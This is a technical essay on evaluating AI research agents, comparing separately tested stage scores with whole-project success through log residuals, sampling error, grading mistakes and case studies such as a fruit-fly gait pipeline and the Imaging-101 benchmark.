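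Suppose an agent completes the analysis stage 90% of the time when the dataset is well documented and 50% of the time when the data are correct but the column names are cryptic. An evaluator who tests this stage separately, on equal numbers of each kind of dataset, will measure 70%. If 90% of the datasets that the agent cleans itself have cryptic names, it will complete the analysis on those datasets only 54% of the time. Something similar seems to happen in *DrSai* (2026), a system of agents for analysing particle-physics data, in which one step was difficult partly because it relied on variable names that earlier steps had created.

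How much of the earlier work the agent receives also matters. A correct intermediate answer may leave out an assumption that the next step needs. Passing on the full reasoning supplies the assumption but may also pass on unchecked mistakes, since a correct answer can come from faulty reasoning.

The paper's experiments with pairs of mathematics problems suggest that component scores can be very sensitive to these choices. The second problem in each pair did not depend on the first, yet four DeepSeek models solved it 36.2% of the time on average when the prompt contained nothing about the first problem, 57.2% when it contained the first answer, and 58.3% when it also contained the reasoning. A problem counted as solved if any of several continuations was correct. The prompts also differed in their instructions, so the gain may have little to do with the first answer. Whatever the cause, an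 evaluator could get component scores 21 points apart from two prompts that both contain everything needed to solve the problem. If the first stage had a success rate of 60%, multiplying the component scores would give 22% with one prompt and 34% with the other.

Evaluators can reduce the mismatch by starting each test from a sample of the agent's own correct results, as Højmark and colleagues did. However, if the agent struggles to work with its own correct but awkward results, this then lowers the component score and no longer shows up in the residual. Whether that is desirable depends on what integration ability should include. Someone who thinks it includes producing datasets that are easy to use later would want to keep the evaluator's clean starting points and treat the difference as a finding.

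### Checkpoints that give something away

A checkpoint may also contain information that the agent would have to discover in a full run. Suppose an agent locates the fault in a program 60% of the time and, once it knows the location, repairs it 90% of the time. If the stage test identifies the faulty function for the agent, the component score is 90%, but the agent completes the full task only 54% of the time. The 36-point gap appears because the evaluator omitted the fault-finding stage when multiplying the component scores.

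Knowing the right plan may help in the same way. *Imaging-101* (2026) tests coding agents on computational imaging, in which programs reconstruct images from scientific measurements. It tests planning, individual code modules and the whole task separately. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 45% of the tasks it had planned correctly and 14% of the others, or 30% overall. If the evaluator had supplied a correct plan every time, success might have approached 45%, and the unaided runs would then seem to fall 15 points short of the prediction. The real effect of supplying a plan is probably smaller, because the tasks the model planned correctly may also have been easier to carry out.

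Reference solutions can leak through a checkpoint too. If the evaluator builds the checkpoint from a finished project, the names of empty functions or the folder layout may show the agent how the reference solution continues.

A gap can appear when the full-run instructions leave out requirements that the stage instructions include. Wan and colleagues found 18 chains that none of their 19 models passed in 1,710 attempts. In all 18, the grader checked intermediate steps that the short overall instruction didn't mention. Including these chains lowers the success rate on chains of 20 from 74% to 61%. A reference solution passes, so the chains are solvable, but the researchers left open whether the missing instructions or the models' limits caused the failures. If the instructions were the cause, a comparison with separately tested subtasks would overstate any shortfall by up to 13 points.

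Peng and colleagues propose testing stages in two versions, one that states the goal of the stage and one that gives only the goal of the whole project. The difference in success shows how much the extra information helps. Evaluators could instead give the agent the same detailed instructions in the full run, but they would no longer be testing whether it can plan the project.

Neither approach removes every hint. An agent given a folder of clean, finished data can tell that the earlier work succeeded and can often guess what to do next. There is also disagreement over whether integration ability includes working out which stages a project needs, and no test design can settle it. If it does, a shortfall caused by the missing plan is part of what the evaluator wants to measure.

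### Unequal budgets

Separate tests can give an agent more time, tokens or retries in total than the full run does. Suppose each attempt at a stage succeeds 70% of the time, the agent can tell whether an attempt worked, and every stage test allows three attempts. The agent then passes each stage 97% of the time, and the product for four stages is 90%. If the full run allows only six attempts altogether, the agent completes it 74% of the time. The gap of about 15 points arises because the full run allows six attempts while the separate tests allow twelve.

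Real evaluations contain such differences. In the experiments with pairs of mathematics problems, a model had up to 10,240 tokens to work on both problems when they came in one prompt, but up to 10,240 for each when they came one after the other. The retry limit can also affect scores, as most models in *DrSai* did better on subtasks when it rose from one to nine.

Giving the full run the same total budget still biases the comparison. The agent in the example can divide its 12 attempts freely, so it can use attempts saved on one stage for another that goes badly. It will complete the project 99.8% of the time, 10 percentage points more often than the product predicts. Peng and colleagues therefore want evaluators to make the comparison both ways where they can, with equal limits for each stage and with an equal total.

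If the end-to-end run has the same total token budget as the stage tests combined, a remaining shortfall is stronger evidence of weak integration, because the agent could have divided its budget as those tests did. Even then, the same number of tokens may not cover the same amount of work. In a long run, the agent may have to use part of its budget to reread its own files, while a checkpoint test can begin with a short summary.

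### Stages cut too fine or too coarse

If evaluators divide a project too finely, they may count one failure several times. Suppose an agent cleans a dataset correctly 80% of the time, and any mistake makes all five checks fail. An evaluator who treats the checks as five independent stages will calculate 0.8⁵ and expect 33% success. The agent will succeed 80% of the time, so the residual will be −47 points even if the agent has no exceptional skill at integration.

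How well agents seem to integrate their work can depend on the number of checks per task. *FACET* (2026), which generates command-line tasks for agents, reports that agents passed 89.4% of individual checks but passed every check in only 20.9% of runs. If the checks were independent, multiplying their pass rates would predict about that result for tasks with 14 checks. With 30 checks per task, the product would be only 3%, and the same agents would seem to integrate their work remarkably well. *FACET* notes that one underlying error may trigger several failed checks, in which case the product would be too low. Both reported figures come from full runs, so they aren't component scores and only illustrate the arithmetic.

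When evaluators test stages from checkpoints, dividing the task into more stages tends to widen the gap, because each added checkpoint replaces some of the agent's own work with correct work from the evaluator. With fewer stages, more integration problems fall inside a stage and don't show up in the gap, which is why merging two stages in the four-stage study shrank its gap.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* points out that the results of small steps are easier to check but require more checks, while a large step may pass on information that is harder to verify.

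Evaluators can merge checks that nearly always fail together and end each stage where it produces a testable result. Peng and colleagues also want domain experts to write or review the division into stages, and they would accept a language model's help only if every acceptance test is run against known correct answers. Their main safeguard is to repeat the calculation with several reasonable divisions, but this fails if the divisions share a flaw. If the checkpoints in every division reveal the plan, for example, all the divisions may produce the same false gap.

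### Feedback and recovery in the full run

An agent that repairs its own early mistakes in the full run can make the residual negative, because the product baseline treats those failures as final. A negative residual can also hide unexpected failures, as the results for Claude Opus 4.6 in *Imaging-101* show. In the separate tests, the model got both the plan and the code modules right on 7 of 57 tasks. An evaluator who considered both necessary would expect it to complete those seven, or 12%. It completed 17 tasks, or 30%, so the residual is −18 points. But it completed only five of the seven tasks on which it had passed both tests. The other 12 successes were on tasks where it had failed at least one test, including three where it had failed both. The residual therefore combines two unexpected failures, which might be integration problems, with 12 unexpected successes.

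*Imaging-101* attributes some of those successes to recovery, in which the agent reflects on its work and corrects it. In others, the agent used a different method from the one the planning test required and still produced an image within the permitted margin of error, which suggests that the planning test was too strict. A few more may be due to chance, since a model that fails a module once may write it correctly the next time.

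Reporting unexpected failures and unexpected successes separately, as in this example, keeps them from cancelling out. Evaluators can also forbid the agent to return to finished stages. The full run then matches the product baseline more closely, but it is a poorer guide to how the agent would perform in practice. The checkpoint simulator that Peng and colleagues suggest includes recovery in the prediction, if the evaluator can estimate how often recovery happens. That is difficult when the clue that prompts recovery appears only in a full run, as when an odd final estimate leads the agent to discover a mistake in the data. Noticing such a clue is arguably a good example of integration ability, and a baseline that already allows for it would remove it from the residual.

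## How many runs does it take to tell a residual from noise?

Suppose an agent passes each of a project's four stages 80% of the time but completes the whole project only 20% of the time. Its expected success rate is 41%, so it completes about half as many projects as predicted, and the log residual (the logarithm of expected over observed success) is 0.72. Chance could easily produce a gap this large if the evaluator ran each stage test and the whole project only 20 times.

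### The standard error of the log residual

Peng and colleagues give an approximate formula for the variance of the log residual, which describes how much the residual would scatter if the evaluator repeated all the tests:

variance ≈ sum over stages of (1 − qᵢ)/(mᵢqᵢ) + (1 − P)/(m₀P)

Here qᵢ is the pass rate at stage i, mᵢ is the number of tests of that stage, P is the end-to-end success rate, and m₀ is the number of full runs. A pass rate q measured in m independent runs has variance q(1 − q)/m. A small error in q shifts log q by the error divided by q, so the variance of log q is q(1 − q)/m divided by q², or (1 − q)/(mq). The log residual adds and subtracts several such logarithms, so if the estimates are independent, its variance is the sum of theirs.

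In the example, each stage contributes 0.2/(20 × 0.8), or 0.0125, and the full runs contribute 0.8/(20 × 0.2), or 0.2. The total is 0.25, so the standard error is its square root, 0.5. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from −0.26 to 1.70. The agent may therefore do slightly better than predicted, or the prediction may be more than five times too high. With 100 runs of each, the standard error falls to 0.22 and the interval runs from 0.28 to 1.16, which excludes zero.

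With 20 runs of each stage and of the whole project, an evaluator would detect a real halving of expected success only about 30% of the time. The estimates that reached statistical significance would also be too large, because they would have to exceed 0.98, a factor of 2.7, when the true factor is two. Detecting the halving 80% of the time takes about 76 runs of each. Detecting the smaller shortfall in the earlier four-stage study, from 55% to 35%, equally often takes about 96.

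Most of the uncertainty (four fifths of the variance in the example) comes from the full runs, because a low success rate is harder to estimate precisely on a log scale. Doing more full runs and fewer stage tests helps only a little, because each full run takes more effort. If a full run takes as much effort as four stage tests, the best split of the same total effort is about 27 full runs and 13 tests of each stage, which lowers the standard error from 0.50 to 0.47.

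It takes even more data to find the stage where the shortfall appears. In the four-stage study, 100 runs of each kind are enough to show that the total residual of 0.45 is above zero. Three stages contribute to it, but only the term for running the experiment is clearly above zero, at 0.27 with a standard error of 0.10. The term for the analysis is 0.12 with a standard error of 0.08, so the agent may have no shortfall at that stage.

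### When no run succeeds

An agent with a true success rate of 5% has a 36% chance of failing all of its first 20 full runs. If it does, the evaluator has to divide by an observed success rate of zero, which makes the log residual and its variance infinite. On the ordinary percentage scale, the usual formula instead gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that an agent with no observed successes may still have a true success rate above zero.

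One common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to the counts. Twenty failures in 20 runs then give an estimated success rate of 2.4%, and with an expected success rate of 41%, the log residual is 2.8. But 100 failures in 100 runs give a residual of 4.4, so the residual depends heavily on how many runs the evaluator did.

At 95% confidence, 20 straight failures rule out a true success rate above 14%. If the component scores behind the 41% prediction are accurate, the prediction is at least 2.9 times the true rate, and the log residual is at least 1.1. For a weaker agent that passes each stage 60% of the time, the predicted success rate is only 13%, which is below the 14% limit, so the same 20 failures would not establish a shortfall.

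The log residual is undefined when expected and observed success are both zero. The fruit-fly agents come close to this case, because they all failed one stage when tested on it alone and never completed the whole analysis. Leaving out agents with no successes would bias an average across models, since it would remove some of the agents with the largest shortfalls. Peng and colleagues want evaluators to decide in advance how to treat zeros and to choose tasks where predicted success is not close to zero.

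### More runs or more projects

The variance formula treats every run as an independent trial of one project, but a benchmark has many projects of different difficulty, and an agent's result on the same project can change from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this run-to-run variation by running coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Each agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied at temperature 0, a setting meant to make output repeatable. Two runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their text, and small differences could grow. In one pair, the wording differed slightly just before one run searched a single file and the other searched the whole folder, and only the second run solved the task.

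The typical standard deviation was 1.5 points. For a benchmark of 20 projects with a similar mix of difficulty, it would be five times as large, or about 7.5 points. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more, because early differences have more time to spread, but they didn't test this.

Milletarì and Kundu separate the two kinds of variation. If an evaluator tests M tasks N times each, the variance of the average success rate is

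variance = (τ² + w/N) ÷ M

where τ² is the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and w is the average variance of a single run's outcome within a task. More runs per task shrink only w/N, while more tasks shrink both parts.

In one numerical example, 20 simulated tasks have true success rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the agent attempts each task 20 times. The average success rate is 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 points. An evaluator who treated the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks would calculate a standard error of 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure. Unlimited attempts at 20 such tasks would only reduce the standard error to about 6.5 points, whereas one attempt at each of 400 tasks would reduce it to 2.5.

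The large standard error applies only if the evaluator wants to generalise to other tasks of the same kind. For a statement about these 20 tasks alone, the τ² term drops out and more runs are enough to reduce the error. An evaluator who repeats the fruit-fly analysis hundreds of times can learn precisely how an agent does on that pipeline, but not whether the agent has the same trouble on others. Generalising also assumes that the tasks are independent draws from a wider population, which is doubtful when someone picked them for being hard or derived several from one source.

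For a residual, τ² is the variance of the residual between projects, which can be much smaller than the variance of the success rates. Milletarì and Kundu give an example that compares a model before and after further training. On 104 booking tasks, the two versions succeeded 53.4% and 62.7% of the time, with standard errors of 3.3 and 3.5 points. The difference would have a standard error of 4.8 points if the two averages were independent, but it was only 1.1 points because both versions attempted the same tasks. A hard task lowers both averages, so its effect largely cancels in the difference.

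Expected and observed success are linked in the same way if they come from the same projects, so Peng and colleagues recommend a bootstrap over complete tasks. The evaluator draws projects at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, and keeps each project's stage tests and full runs together. Drawing them separately would sometimes combine the component scores of easy projects with the full runs of hard ones. The evaluator then recalculates the residual for several thousand such samples and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

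Shared tasks can make the simple formula's variance too low or too high, although Peng and colleagues write that they make it too low. A hard project tends to lower all four component scores, which makes the prediction less certain than the formula implies. It also tends to lower end-to-end success, which makes the gap between predicted and actual success more certain. The bootstrap accounts for both effects.

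### Grading mistakes

More runs don't remove an error that the grader makes every time. Peng and colleagues cite an audit from *DeepSWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, in which an AI judge re-examined graded runs. The judge disagreed with 1.4% of the verdicts from its hand-written checks and 32.4% of the verdicts from tests inherited from pull requests, the code changes such tasks are based on. They warn that at the higher rate, grading error alone could be larger than a small residual.

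Even hand-written checks miss errors. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) removed one block of changes at a time from *DeepSWE*'s reference solutions. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete solution still received full marks. Across six benchmarks, they found that checks were sometimes too strict but more often too lenient. One check for a medical-style survival analysis passed a solution that had replaced the survival times with random numbers. In another benchmark, a model judge changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks when it scored the same input twice. Repeated grading averages out the judge's inconsistency, but it doesn't correct a check that accepts random survival times in every run.

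Graders also fail correct work. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of whole physics projects, the experts who contributed the tasks examined one leading model's runs and found that nine of 168 had been wrongly marked as failures. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), Dong, Ma and colleagues re-examined 150 recorded failures and found that the agent had done the task correctly in 10.7% of them.

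That 10.7% is a share of failures, and the share of correct work that the grader rejects can be much larger. Suppose an agent officially passes 20 of 100 runs. If 10.7% of the 80 failures were really successes, the agent succeeded about 29 times and the grader rejected 30% of its correct work. If the agent officially passes 60 runs, the same 10.7% means the grader rejected only 7% of its correct work. The same share of mistaken failures can therefore distort scores for whole projects, which agents seldom complete, much more than scores for single stages.

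How grading mistakes affect the residual depends on where they occur. In the table below, an agent with no integration problem passes each of four stages 80% of the time, and the grader fails 10% of correct work at random.

| Where the grader makes mistakes | Expected success | Observed success | Log residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 41% | 41% | 0 |
| Final result only | 41% | 37% | 0.11 |
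| Stage tests only | 27% | 41% | −0.42 |
| Stage tests and final result | 27% | 37% | −0.32 |
| Every stage, in both stage tests and full runs | 27% | 27% | 0 |

Multiplying the component scores counts the 10% loss four times, while grading only the final result counts it once. The grader can therefore make an ordinary agent seem unusually good at integrating its work. Grading every stage of the full run with the checks used in the stage tests cancels the error, if those checks make mistakes equally often in both settings.

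Having a language model write the stage checks saves effort but risks a much larger distortion. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 models at writing such checks and found that the checks accepted between 21% and 70% of valid solutions, depending on the model. Even at 70%, a correct project would pass all four of a set of independent checks only 24% of the time.

Wrongly accepted work matters most when success is rare. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relation:

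graded rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Sensitivity is the share of correct work that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of faulty work that it fails. If a judge passes all correct work and 5% of faulty work, a true success rate of 80% becomes 81%, but a true rate of 5% becomes nearly 10%. A lenient judge can therefore nearly double a low end-to-end success rate while hardly changing high component scores, which makes the gap between them look smaller than it is.

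An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can solve the relation for the true rate:

true rate = (graded rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with error rates estimated from a calibration set with known correct verdicts. The agent from the start of this section had graded rates of 80% per stage and 20% for the whole project. If the judge's sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 95%, the agent's true rates are 88% and 18%. Expected success on the whole project then rises to 61%, and the log residual grows from 0.72 to 1.23.

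The correction works poorly with a weak judge. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), it becomes unstable when the divisor is small. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, the divisor is 0.2, so the correction multiplies any sampling error in the graded rate by five.

The judge's error rates are themselves estimates, so the confidence interval should include their uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for GPT-5.4, which judged whether pairs of review comments made similar points. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers resampled whole papers, redrew the judge's sensitivity and specificity from their likely ranges, and applied the correction. They had to assume that the judge made mistakes equally often on all kinds of pairs, which they call plausible but untested. This assumption is harder to defend for a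 residual, because a judge that grades a cleaned dataset well may miss much more in the report of a whole project.

### Ranking models by their residuals

Showing that agents have a shortfall on average is easier than showing which agent has the larger one. If two models each have a residual with a standard error of 0.5, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.71. One residual would have to exceed the other by about 1.4, a factor of four, for the evaluator to tell them apart. With 100 runs of everything, a factor of about 1.9 would be enough.

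Psychologists met the same problem when they subtracted one test score from another to measure learning or personality. They describe a score's precision by its reliability, the share of its variance between people that reflects true differences and not measurement error. Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change" — or Should We?*, examined the reliability of such differences. When two scores have equal variances and the same reliability r, and correlate with each other at c, the classical result is

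reliability of the difference = (r − c) ÷ (1 − c)

If two scores each have a reliability of 0.9 and correlate at 0.8, their difference has a reliability of only 0.5, because subtraction removes most of what the scores have in common but none of their independent errors. If each score has a variance of 1, the difference has a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.8), or 0.4. Each score has an error variance of 0.1, and these add up to 0.2, which is half the variance of the difference.

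Component scores and end-to-end success are likely to correlate strongly, because a more capable model tends to do better on both. If both measures have a reliability of 0.9, the reliability of their difference would fall to 0.33 at a correlation of 0.85. A regression baseline hardly helps, since at a correlation of 0.8 the residual has a reliability of 0.54, compared with 0.50 for the simple difference.

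If true residuals and errors follow normal distributions, a reliability of 0.5 means a ranking puts one in four pairs of models in the wrong order. Repeating the whole evaluation would reverse one in three pairs. A model's measured distance from the average would be about twice its likely true distance, so the models at the top and bottom would tend to move towards the middle when tested again.

The number of runs needed for a ranking depends on how much models really differ. Suppose their true log residuals have a standard deviation of 0.3, and all have success rates close to those in the first example. Then:

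| Runs of each stage and of the whole project | Standard error | Reliability | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 20% |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 10% |

Later psychometricians thought the verdict on difference scores had been too harsh. Williams and Zimmerman (1996), in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, showed that the textbook case of equal variances and equal reliabilities is the least favourable one. If end-to-end scores vary twice as much between models as predicted scores do, the reliability in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.72. Errors that affect both scores alike also help, because subtraction cancels them. With an error correlation of 0.5 and the true scores unchanged, the reliability would be 0.67. Williams and Zimmerman also stressed that reliability depends on the population tested, so a residual could separate varied models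 well but similar ones badly. They argued only that difference scores can't be dismissed on statistical grounds alone, not that they are usually reliable.

Unequal variances increase the reliability of a residual ranking more than its usefulness. When end-to-end scores vary twice as much as predictions, the residual correlates at −0.89 with the end-to-end score, compared with −0.32 when the variances are equal. The ranking becomes more repeatable mainly because it gets closer to the reverse of the end-to-end ranking, which an evaluator could get without any stage tests.

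Residuals that cannot rank models can still reveal a problem the models share. If every model had a true log residual of 0.7, the differences between their measured residuals would all be noise, and the residuals' reliability would be zero. But if the errors were independent, with a standard error of 0.5 for each model, the average over 20 models would have a standard error of 0.11. Overall and Woodward (1975), in *Unreliability of difference scores*, called a similar contrast in experiments a paradox. Humphreys and Drasgow (1989), in *Paradoxes, contradictions, and illusions*, argued in a later exchange that imprecise language had made it seem contradictory, and that a powerful test still requires reliable measurement of the outcome.

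Cronbach and Furby also raised an objection that more runs cannot answer. They saw little reason to believe that subtracting one score from another with a fixed weight would capture a psychological trait, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who claimed it did. They advised keeping the two scores separate and finding out which combination best predicts the other things the trait should affect. For integration ability, that would mean checking whether component scores and end-to-end success together predict a model's performance on new projects better than end-to-end success alone.

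## Do research agents do worse on a whole project than their stage scores predict?

Few evaluations of research agents report results for both separate stages and whole projects, and their results conflict. In the fruit-fly study, agents did worse at several stages in the full pipeline than in separate tests. On a set of scientific imaging tasks, agents completed more whole tasks than their separate scores predict. Two other benchmarks show a large gap between partial and full completion, but multiplying the partial scores predicts a gap at least as large.

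### The fruit-fly pipeline

Horstmann and colleagues' June 2026 study is based on an experiment to find which neurons affect how fruit flies walk. Scientists use light to change the activity of chosen neurons, film groups of flies, and measure how long each foot stays on the ground. The software for the seven stages averages about 447 lines of code per stage.

The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each in its developer's own scaffold (Claude Code and Codex) and in a third, Terminus-2. Both developers have since released stronger models. Each of the four configurations attempted every stage three times from prepared inputs, for 12 trials per stage.

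| Stage | What the agent's software has to do | Trials passed, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Body tracking | Follow several flies through a video without mixing them up | 0 |
| Registration | Convert positions from pixels to millimetres in a shared coordinate system | 8 |
| Keypoint tracking | Locate 21 points on each fly's body | 9 |
| Feature computation | Calculate measures of movement from given equations | 10 |
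| Walking classification | Detect when a fly is walking forward | 11 |
| Gait segmentation | Mark when each leg is on the ground | 2 |
| Statistical comparison | Test whether the light changed how long feet stay on the ground | 8 |

Horstmann and colleagues graded the agent's software against the scientists' solutions to find out whether a scientist would trust it in place of their own. Agents typically developed their software on three videos, and the researchers then ran it on all 44. For most stages, a trial passed if at least 95% of the test cases met a set threshold. For instance, a walking classifier had to be at least 95% as accurate as the scientists' classifier. In the last stage, the agent had to match the scientists' conclusions for all ten genetic lines of flies, at three levels of statistical significance.

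A few component scores depend heavily on these thresholds. Halving the permitted error would have turned every pass in feature computation into a failure, while doubling it would have let Codex pass gait segmentation in all three trials. But doubling it left 92% of all verdicts unchanged, and body tracking failed at every setting the researchers tried.

The best configuration averaged 0.044 on body tracking, on a scale where 1 is a pass. Agents had no labelled examples for this stage and no measure of success to optimise, so they had to judge their own results, and they judged them poorly. In six of the eight trials with more than one version, the agent submitted a version worse than an earlier one. For keypoint tracking, agents had labelled images and a target accuracy, and their later versions were usually better.

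### What changed in the full pipeline

Only Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 attempted the whole analysis. Each did three runs with instructions for all seven stages and three with only the raw data and the scientific goal. The table compares the runs with full instructions to the same agents' separate stage tests. Each entry is the number of passes in three trials.

| Stage | Claude Code, alone | Claude Code, full pipeline | Codex, alone | Codex, full pipeline |
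|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body tracking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Registration | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Keypoint tracking | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Walking classification | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Statistical comparison | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The product baseline is useless here because neither agent ever passed body tracking, so expected and observed success are both zero. Perfect body tracking wouldn't change this, since both agents also failed gait segmentation in every separate trial. An evaluator also can't calculate the usual stage terms, because no run got past the first stage.

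The middle three rows of the table are more informative because Horstmann and colleagues graded those stages independently of the agent's earlier results. For example, they tested the keypoint models on images that the agent's body tracking had not affected. A bad result at an earlier stage therefore could not directly lower these scores. Together, the two agents passed the three stages in 16 of 18 separate trials but only 5 of 18 times in the pipeline. The agents had the same stage instructions in both settings, so missing information doesn't explain the drop.

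The drop is most convincing for keypoint tracking, which went from passing all six trials to passing one of six. If the setting made no difference, chance would produce a split this uneven less than 2% of the time. The drop is less clear for registration, where Claude Code went from two passes to none but its average score barely moved, from 1.93 to 1.92. This is because two of its three pipeline attempts met the thresholds on average but missed the stricter 95% rule. All 18 pipeline results come from six runs, and one bad run can fail several stages at once.

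### Why the stages got worse

Some of the failures were the file-format errors mentioned earlier, which prevented the researchers from evaluating nearly half of the keypoint models and walking classifiers that the agents submitted in the full pipeline.

These errors had a large effect on Codex's scores. The published means and standard deviations are only possible if two of its three keypoint models and two of its three classifiers scored exactly zero, as a file that can't be evaluated would. The remaining classifier scored about 3.4, where 1 is a pass. Given the mean and spread of Codex's separate classifier tests, none of the classifiers in those tests could have scored even half as high, so Codex could evidently still train a good classifier in the middle of a long project. The zeros count as poor integration if the definition includes delivering a part in the form the rest of the project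 needs, which is reasonable to include.

The agents also chose simpler methods in the pipeline. Claude Code trained its keypoint models for fewer passes through the data. Codex had used data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, in every separate test, but left it out of the pipeline. The walking classifiers lacked measures of how a fly's movement changes over a short time, though every classifier from the separate tests had them.

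Horstmann and colleagues attribute this to difficulty with long tasks and long instructions. The agents may instead have shortened training to save time. Every task had a time limit, and if the pipeline allowed less time per stage than the separate tests did, shorter training would be a sensible response to the tighter limit.

Agents were also poor at judging how long their programs had been running. In one pipeline run, Claude Code started training a keypoint model and checked on it 11 minutes later. It mistook 7.6 hours of processor time, summed over many cores, for elapsed time and stopped the training. The researchers found four such cases across the study, with overestimates of 13 to 42 times. Long projects give an agent more chances to make this mistake, but the mistake is hard to classify as a failure to combine stages.

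Claude Code handled one part of managing a long project well. In all six of its whole-pipeline runs, it started a slow program in the background and worked on another part of the analysis while the program ran. Codex ran the slow programs one after another and waited for each to finish.

### The final statistical stage

Opus 4.6 passed the statistical comparison in all six separate trials, three in each scaffold, but in none of the full runs. Unlike the three stages above, the comparison depends on everything before it. To locate the cause, Horstmann and colleagues replaced some of the intermediate results from the full runs with gold inputs and reran the rest of the agent's software. The table shows how many genetic lines the agents judged correctly, out of 30 (ten lines in each of three trials).

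| Input to the agent's software | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own earlier results | 14 | 9 |
| Correct body tracking, the rest its own | 16 | 10 |
| Correct results from every earlier stage | 28 | 25 |
| Separate test of the statistical stage | 30 | 22 |

Correct body tracking hardly helped, but the later stages were also failing, so tracking errors could still have done harm. Even with correct tracks, the two agents passed feature computation in only one of six pipeline attempts, compared with six of six trials of that stage alone, and they never passed gait segmentation. Gait segmentation measures how long each foot is on the ground, and the final stage compares those times. An agent that fails gait segmentation when tested alone should be expected to fail the final comparison even without an integration problem.

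Giving the statistical software from the full runs correct inputs from every earlier stage restored most of the score. Claude Code's software got 28 lines right, two fewer than in the separate tests, and Codex's got three more than in its own. The software the agents wrote at the end of a long project was therefore about as good as what they wrote for that stage alone, and most of the collapse at the final stage came from the earlier results fed into it.

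The partial scores in the first row make the whole-pipeline runs look better than they were. Across all 12 runs, the agents found one of 48 significant effects. If four lines in each run had a significant effect, an analysis that reported no effects would have judged 18 of 30 lines correctly, more than either agent did.

Planning does not seem to have been the main obstacle, since the agents did little better when the instructions spelled out every stage. Claude Code averaged 47% of lines correct either way, and Codex averaged 30% with the instructions and 23% without. When the agents had to work out the stages themselves, they merged several or replaced them with cruder shortcuts. The run that merged the most stages got only one line in ten right. The agents failed almost completely in both versions, so a modest benefit from knowing the plan could easily have gone unnoticed.

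Of the studies discussed here, this one gives the most direct evidence that research agents do some stages worse within a project than in isolation. It covers one pipeline and two agent configurations, with three runs of each version. Its results cannot show how large the shortfall would be for an agent that can complete the project.

### Imaging tasks: better than the product

*Imaging-101*, published in July 2026, is in some ways a better test, because its agents did complete some whole tasks. The table divides its 57 tasks according to which of the separate tests Claude Opus 4.6 had passed, and gives the model's end-to-end success in each group:

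| | All functions correct | Some functions incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Plan correct | 5 of 7 tasks completed | 8 of 22 |
| Plan incorrect | 1 of 6 | 3 of 22 |

*Imaging-101* attributes the two failures in the top left cell to integration errors, such as data shapes or variable names that don't match between files. This is plausible, since neither separate test checks whether the files work together.

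However, seven tasks are too few to measure the size of the problem. The 95% confidence interval for 5 of 7 is about 36% to 92%, so integration errors might affect anywhere from one task in twelve to most of them. The difference between 5 of 7 and 8 of 22 could also easily be due to chance. The separate tests were also easier in some ways. In a function test, the model received the correct plan, the test its code had to pass, and ten rounds to revise its code. In the full run, it had to make its own plan and had five rounds.

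All seven models in the benchmark did better on the full run than their stage scores predict, even though the separate test had more favorable conditions. In the next table, expected success is the share of tasks with a correct plan multiplied by the share with every function correct.

| Model | Plan correct | All functions correct | Expected success | Observed success | Residual in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
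| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51% | 23% | 12% | 30% | −18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 21% | 11% | 19% | −8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40% | 23% | 9% | 14% | −5 |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 2% | 1% | 12% | −12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 16% | 8% | 11% | −3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 53% | 2% | 1% | 7% | −6 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 46% | 12% | 6% | 7% | −1 |

Every model did better than predicted. Multiplying rates averaged over all 57 tasks can make a prediction too low, but that is not the main reason here. Opus 4.6 had both parts right on seven tasks, close to the 6.6 that multiplication predicts. Three models (Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5) completed the whole task more often than they got every function correct. This would be impossible if a model had to pass every function test to complete a task.

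The function tests are stricter than the full run. They compare a function's output with that of a reference program, in some cases to within one part in ten billion, while the full run required only that the image come within about 10% of the reference on two measures of quality. The largest group of function-test failures, 42%, came from code that was mathematically consistent but used a different sign, scale or data order from the reference. A program that uses its own convention throughout can fail these tests and still produce a good image.

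In one task, for instance, the agent had to reconstruct a medical scan from 30 X-ray views. Its functions failed when tested separately because they followed different conventions from the reference. In the full run, its first attempts produced visibly wrong numbers, but by the fifth round it had a different but consistent program that passed. In another task, Opus 4.6 had to reconstruct a video of a black hole. Its plan wrongly assumed that the picture hardly changes between frames, but it still passed because the motion in the test data was slow.

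Some component scores were also low because GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 often used up their budget in the function tests by reasoning at length without writing a program. GLM-5's residual of −12 points, compared with −3 for DeepSeek-V3, therefore doesn't show that GLM-5 is better at integration, because its component score was very low to begin with.

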